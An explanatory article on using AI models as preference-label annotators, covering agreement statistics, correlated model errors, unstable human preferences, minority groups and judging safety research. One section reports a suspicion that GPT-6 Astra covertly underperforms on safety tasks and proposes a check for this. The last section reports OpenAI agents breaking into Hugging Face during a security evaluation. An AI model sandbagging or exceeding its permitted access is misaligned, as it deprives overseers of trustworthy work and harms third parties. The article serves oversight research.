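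The table shows how well two of the annotators agreed with the human labels, measured by kappa and split by whether the annotator had itself answered the question correctly.

| Annotator and reference answer in its prompt | All pairs | Questions it got right | Questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no reference | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, its own answer | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, human reference | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
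| Qwen 2.5 7B, no reference | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, its own answer | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, human reference | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference, its labels had a respectable overall kappa of 0.64. On the questions it had answered wrongly, kappa was 0.14 with a margin of error of 0.17, so those labels may have been no better than chance. A team that looked only at the overall figure would miss this, and a new model often needs correct labels most on the hard questions.

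The best reply is that a correct reference answer removes most of the problem, since it raised GPT-4o's kappa on those questions from 0.14 to 0.80. A person doesn't have to write the reference. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers after people had checked them, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

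Checking the references matters, though, because references that looked right but contained an error lowered kappa to 0.21, compared with 0.46 for no reference. GPT-4 had written the original MT-Bench references, and Krumdick and colleagues found 15 of the 40 wrong or inconsistent.

The paper's abstract also claims that a weak annotator with good references agrees with people more than a strong one with AI-written references. This holds when the models mark single answers, where agreement was 0.63 for Qwen 2.5 7B with human references and 0.52 for GPT-4o with its own. But when the models compare pairs, which is how developers usually collect preference labels, the table shows that GPT-4o agreed with people more, at 0.64 compared with 0.56 for Qwen.

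Stronger models help as well. In Norman and colleagues' tests on JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 29 points higher than GPT-4o. But a developer with a stronger annotator usually wants to train a stronger policy too, and then the questions that matter are harder. Each business question took about an hour to create, and when the best available model can't answer a question, few people may be able to check the reference answer. Many requests, such as one for a eulogy, have no reference answer.

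### Mistakes that models share

Even an annotator that is usually right will approve a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake. Suppose a policy and its annotator each get 10% of questions wrong, and the annotator approves the policy's wrong answer whenever both get the same question wrong. The annotator then approves wrong answers on 1% of all questions if the two models' mistakes are independent, and on 5% if they get half of the same questions wrong.

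Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this overlap called CAPA, which has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The observed agreement is the average probability that two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question. The expected agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if they made their mistakes independently. For questions with k options, it is:

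expected = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. Two models that are 80% accurate on four-option questions should agree 65.3% of the time. If they agree 80% of the time, CAPA is 0.42.

Nine models judged whether other models' free-text answers were correct, without seeing the right answer. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% against 41%. Across all the models, judges tended to give higher marks to models with which they had a higher CAPA, a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. The average correlation was 0.84.

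Part of that correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After the team controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and remained statistically significant for all nine. Using an annotator from another company therefore doesn't rule out favouritism, because models from different companies can make similar mistakes.

The problem may also get worse as models improve. Goel and colleagues studied more than 100 open-weight models and found that the more capable ones made mistakes more similar to those of equally capable models from other developers. Their data predate 2026 models, so they don't show whether the trend has continued.

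To address this, a developer can measure similarity and choose an annotator that differs from the policy. Goel's team found evidence that this helps in training. When larger models learned from smaller models' labels, their accuracy rose by 7.4 points on average, compared with 11.2 points when they learned from the correct answers. The gains were larger on tasks where the two models differed more. Labels from a dissimilar annotator can therefore improve a stronger model, even though the annotator makes many mistakes.

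People share mistakes too, but their mistakes don't all come from training on much the same text, so some should differ from the models'. To find the errors that models share, people need to check a random sample of the answers that the AI approved. If they check only the cases on which several models disagree, they will miss every error that the models have in common.

### Labels with no preference behind them

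All the agreement figures in the earlier sections use human choices as evidence of what people want. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that these choices are often doubtful evidence, especially on questions about values. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people often gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Many seem to have answered without having an opinion.

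The paper distinguishes that case from two others. In one, a rater forms a preference on the spot, so the wording or order of the options affects it. In the other, raters have stable preferences but understand the question differently. For example, one might read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive.

When Ghafouri's team removed the most inconsistent raters from existing datasets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Many of the labels therefore depended on which raters were included. This doesn't mean that 18.6% of the original labels were wrong, because removing any raters can flip a close majority.

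An AI annotator's agreement with human labels proves little if those labels depend on accidents of wording and order. Human feedback has the same problem, because a reward model trained directly on the labels learns the same accidents. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) makes the related point that AI annotators fine-tuned on human judgements inherit the inconsistencies in those judgements. A written constitution does not avoid the problem either if people's unstable judgements are still used to test whether it works.

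Ghafouri and colleagues don't recommend giving up on human labels. They accept that people probably have real preferences when one response is clearly better. For other cases, they suggest repeating some items later, rewording them and changing the order of the options. A real preference should stay the same each time. However, raters who understand "helpful" differently may each answer consistently, so repeating items won't expose the difference. A team also has to ask raters how they interpreted the question.

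These checks work less well on an AI annotator. In Norman's tests, Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts almost perfectly, yet those verdicts often depended on the order of the answers. Passing every check would show only that a model's labels were stable. The model would still produce a firm label for a pair on which people had no view, and a reward model would learn that label as if it were a preference.

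A genuine preference should also predict what people do outside the labelling task. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, compared what AI models produce as engaging answers with votes on 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They ranked each answer only against others to the same question, then had models write answers for different levels of engagement. When asked for higher engagement, the models added more evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Among the real answers, engagement was associated mainly with emotional appeal and memorable expression, and was slightly lower in answers with more explicit reasoning.

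The models in that study wrote answers instead of labelling them, so the study is only indirect evidence about AI annotators. Zhang and colleagues also don't treat votes as direct preferences, because votes depend on how many people saw an answer and when. Even perfect predictions of votes wouldn't settle whether a chatbot should write to win them. Developers would still have to decide whether to value careful reasoning over popularity, though more data can inform that decision.

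### Minority viewpoints

An AI annotator can also match most people's preferences while consistently getting a smaller group's wrong. Suppose 80% of raters belong to one group and 20% to another, and the groups prefer different responses in a fifth of pairs. An AI that always picks the larger group's choice has an overall agreement rate of 96%, but it matches the smaller group on only 80% of pairs.

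Replacement tests can miss this as well. In a simulation of AltRA-Test, Omar and colleagues used a larger and a smaller group, each with its own correct label for every item. An AI that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. The test is designed to check whether an AI preserves the judgement that the pool shares, so a pass does not show whether the AI reflects the views of people who judge differently.

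They propose running the test separately within each group, using only its members' labels, when a team cares about every group. This requires at least three labels per item from each group. They tried it on DICES-350, a set of safety judgements about chatbot conversations, with 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. When they pooled the labels and gave each model its best prompt, two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra) and two Google models (Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B) passed. Only Gemma passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters.

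Each model had 13 tests, so some failures could be due to chance. Human agreement on this dataset was also only 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar's team recommends the test. The failure of three models in the same group more strongly suggests a real problem, though all three were compared with the same human labels. This is a good reason to collect more labels from that group before using any of the three models for safety judgements.

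Many datasets don't record which group a rater belongs to, so Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of their test. It also fails an AI that raises agreement by more than the margin, because an AI that always gives the most popular label hides real disagreement. The models that easily passed on restaurant ratings would fail this version, since they raised alpha by about 0.07 and the margin there is only 0.028. That increase helps a team that wants the best single estimate of each rating, but it is a problem for a team studying how diners differ.

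A majority vote among people also overrides minorities. An advantage of AI is that a developer can write a separate prompt for each group and relabel the data cheaply, but only labels from members of a group can show whether its prompt works. When one chatbot has to serve everybody, someone also has to decide how much weight to give each group.

### Judging safety research

Developers would also like AI to judge work on AI safety, where confirming that a proposal is good takes months of work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two research proposals an experienced safety researcher would prefer. An AI system wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

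At first, the researchers' preferences matched each other's 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. Agreement was 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion. The team then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which the team estimates that another researcher would agree 77% of the time.

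The best of the models tested, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of these labels. Most of the others matched close to 50%, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general benchmarks for AI agents. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test can't rank the models reliably. The gap between Claude Fable 5's 60% and the researchers' 77% is about two and a half standard errors, which is decent evidence that the researchers were better.

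When two proposals answered the same question, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test had missed, the models often made the mistake of focusing on how well each one answered it. The rubric told both the researchers and the models not to do this. Fable 5 matched 69% of the 74 labels on pairs that answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same setup as the 60%, the model matched only about 4 of the 18 labels on pairs that answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' agreement with the labels on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

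A better prompt or a newer model may therefore close much of the gap. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer, but it was the only model that improved with more reasoning in both formats tested.

A model could score 77% and still have poor research judgement, because the labels record what researchers preferred, not which projects turned out well. When the models saw examples of earlier preferences, they often just noted which techniques a particular researcher liked. The researchers also had only 90 minutes to assess about 15 proposals before the discussion, or about six minutes each. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

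AI does much better when researchers can measure the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks already measure. The best methods significantly reduced these failures, but Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

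People still have to choose what to measure. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) argues that this choice is now the main bottleneck. He predicted in March that AI would not replace human judgement in making it within 18 months. The TASTE results are consistent with that view, but they come from one small test.

### Effort that varies with the topic

An AI annotator may be able to judge a pair of responses well and still not do so. In September 2026, the AI publication Transformer quoted a warning from the system card, OpenAI's safety document, for GPT-6 Astra. It said that if the model tried to underperform covertly, OpenAI "would likely be unable to catch it".

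The same article quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra was already doing this on safety tasks it didn't like. This is one employee's suspicion rather than a measurement, and OpenAI's warning is conditional.

Neither statement is evidence that GPT-6 Astra mislabels preference pairs. A model that does poor work on a long research project may still compare two short answers correctly. But a developer who can't rule out covert underperformance can't safely assume that a model's accuracy on ordinary topics carries over to topics such as safety research.

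A drop in accuracy on one topic would barely change the overall agreement rate. If pairs about safety research make up 5% of a dataset and accuracy on them falls from 85% to 75%, the overall rate falls by half a percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop directly, a team would need about 250 human-labelled pairs on safety research and another 250 on other topics.

A first check needs no human labels. The team has the model label the same pairs with two prompts, one that mentions safety research and one that is neutral, and checks whether the verdict changes more often between them than when the same prompt is repeated. If it does, people then judge the affected pairs. The prompt should also let the annotator decline, because if it accepts only "1" or "2", any objection is recorded as a label.

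### What AI feedback does better

Human feedback has enough faults that adding more of it doesn't always improve oversight. In AlpacaFarm, GPT-4's labels were far more consistent than people's, which makes a systematic fault easier to find because it recurs whenever a tester repeats the query.

Written criteria are also easier to inspect than a crowd worker's reasons, which usually go unrecorded. Anyone can read Anthropic's 16 principles and object to one. A developer can change a sentence in the prompt, label the same pairs again and see which labels change. The criteria don't fully describe how a model judges. In the earlier experiments, several models preferred Markdown although no rubric asked for it, but a developer can test for such a preference in an afternoon.

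People also can't label as many pairs as AI can. Liu and colleagues used 26 million preference pairs to train their reward models. At AlpacaFarm's price of 30 cents a label, human labels for all of them would have cost $7.8 million. Without AI, most of those pairs would realistically have gone unlabelled, so requiring a person to judge every pair would leave far more of a model's behaviour unexamined.

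Having people approve every AI label isn't a good compromise either. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people asked to review AI judgements may approve them without checking, and that tedious work makes experts disengage. It recommends that people identify the information that matters and leave most of the work to AI. For the alpaca question, an expert could write down that alpacas are related to camels, that farmers keep them for fleece and that people don't ride them. The AI could then check thousands of answers against those three facts.

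### Decisions that developers keep for people

Developers already divide the work roughly this way. Anthropic's researchers chose the principles for Constitutional AI, Liu's team had people make the final decision on the labels that guided the rest, and Lee's team had people judge the finished policies.

People also decide whether training should continue. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. *Path to Astra* reports that the company then paused certain frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened its monitoring, network controls and alignment training. OpenAI held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August, after setting stricter safety and security requirements.

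An AI annotator could have supplied evidence for that decision, for instance by sorting through records of the agents' actions. It couldn't have decided how much risk was acceptable or been accountable to Hugging Face if the new controls had failed. OpenAI says it set those requirements itself. Keeping such decisions for people inside the company gives no say to the people outside it, who bear some of the risk.
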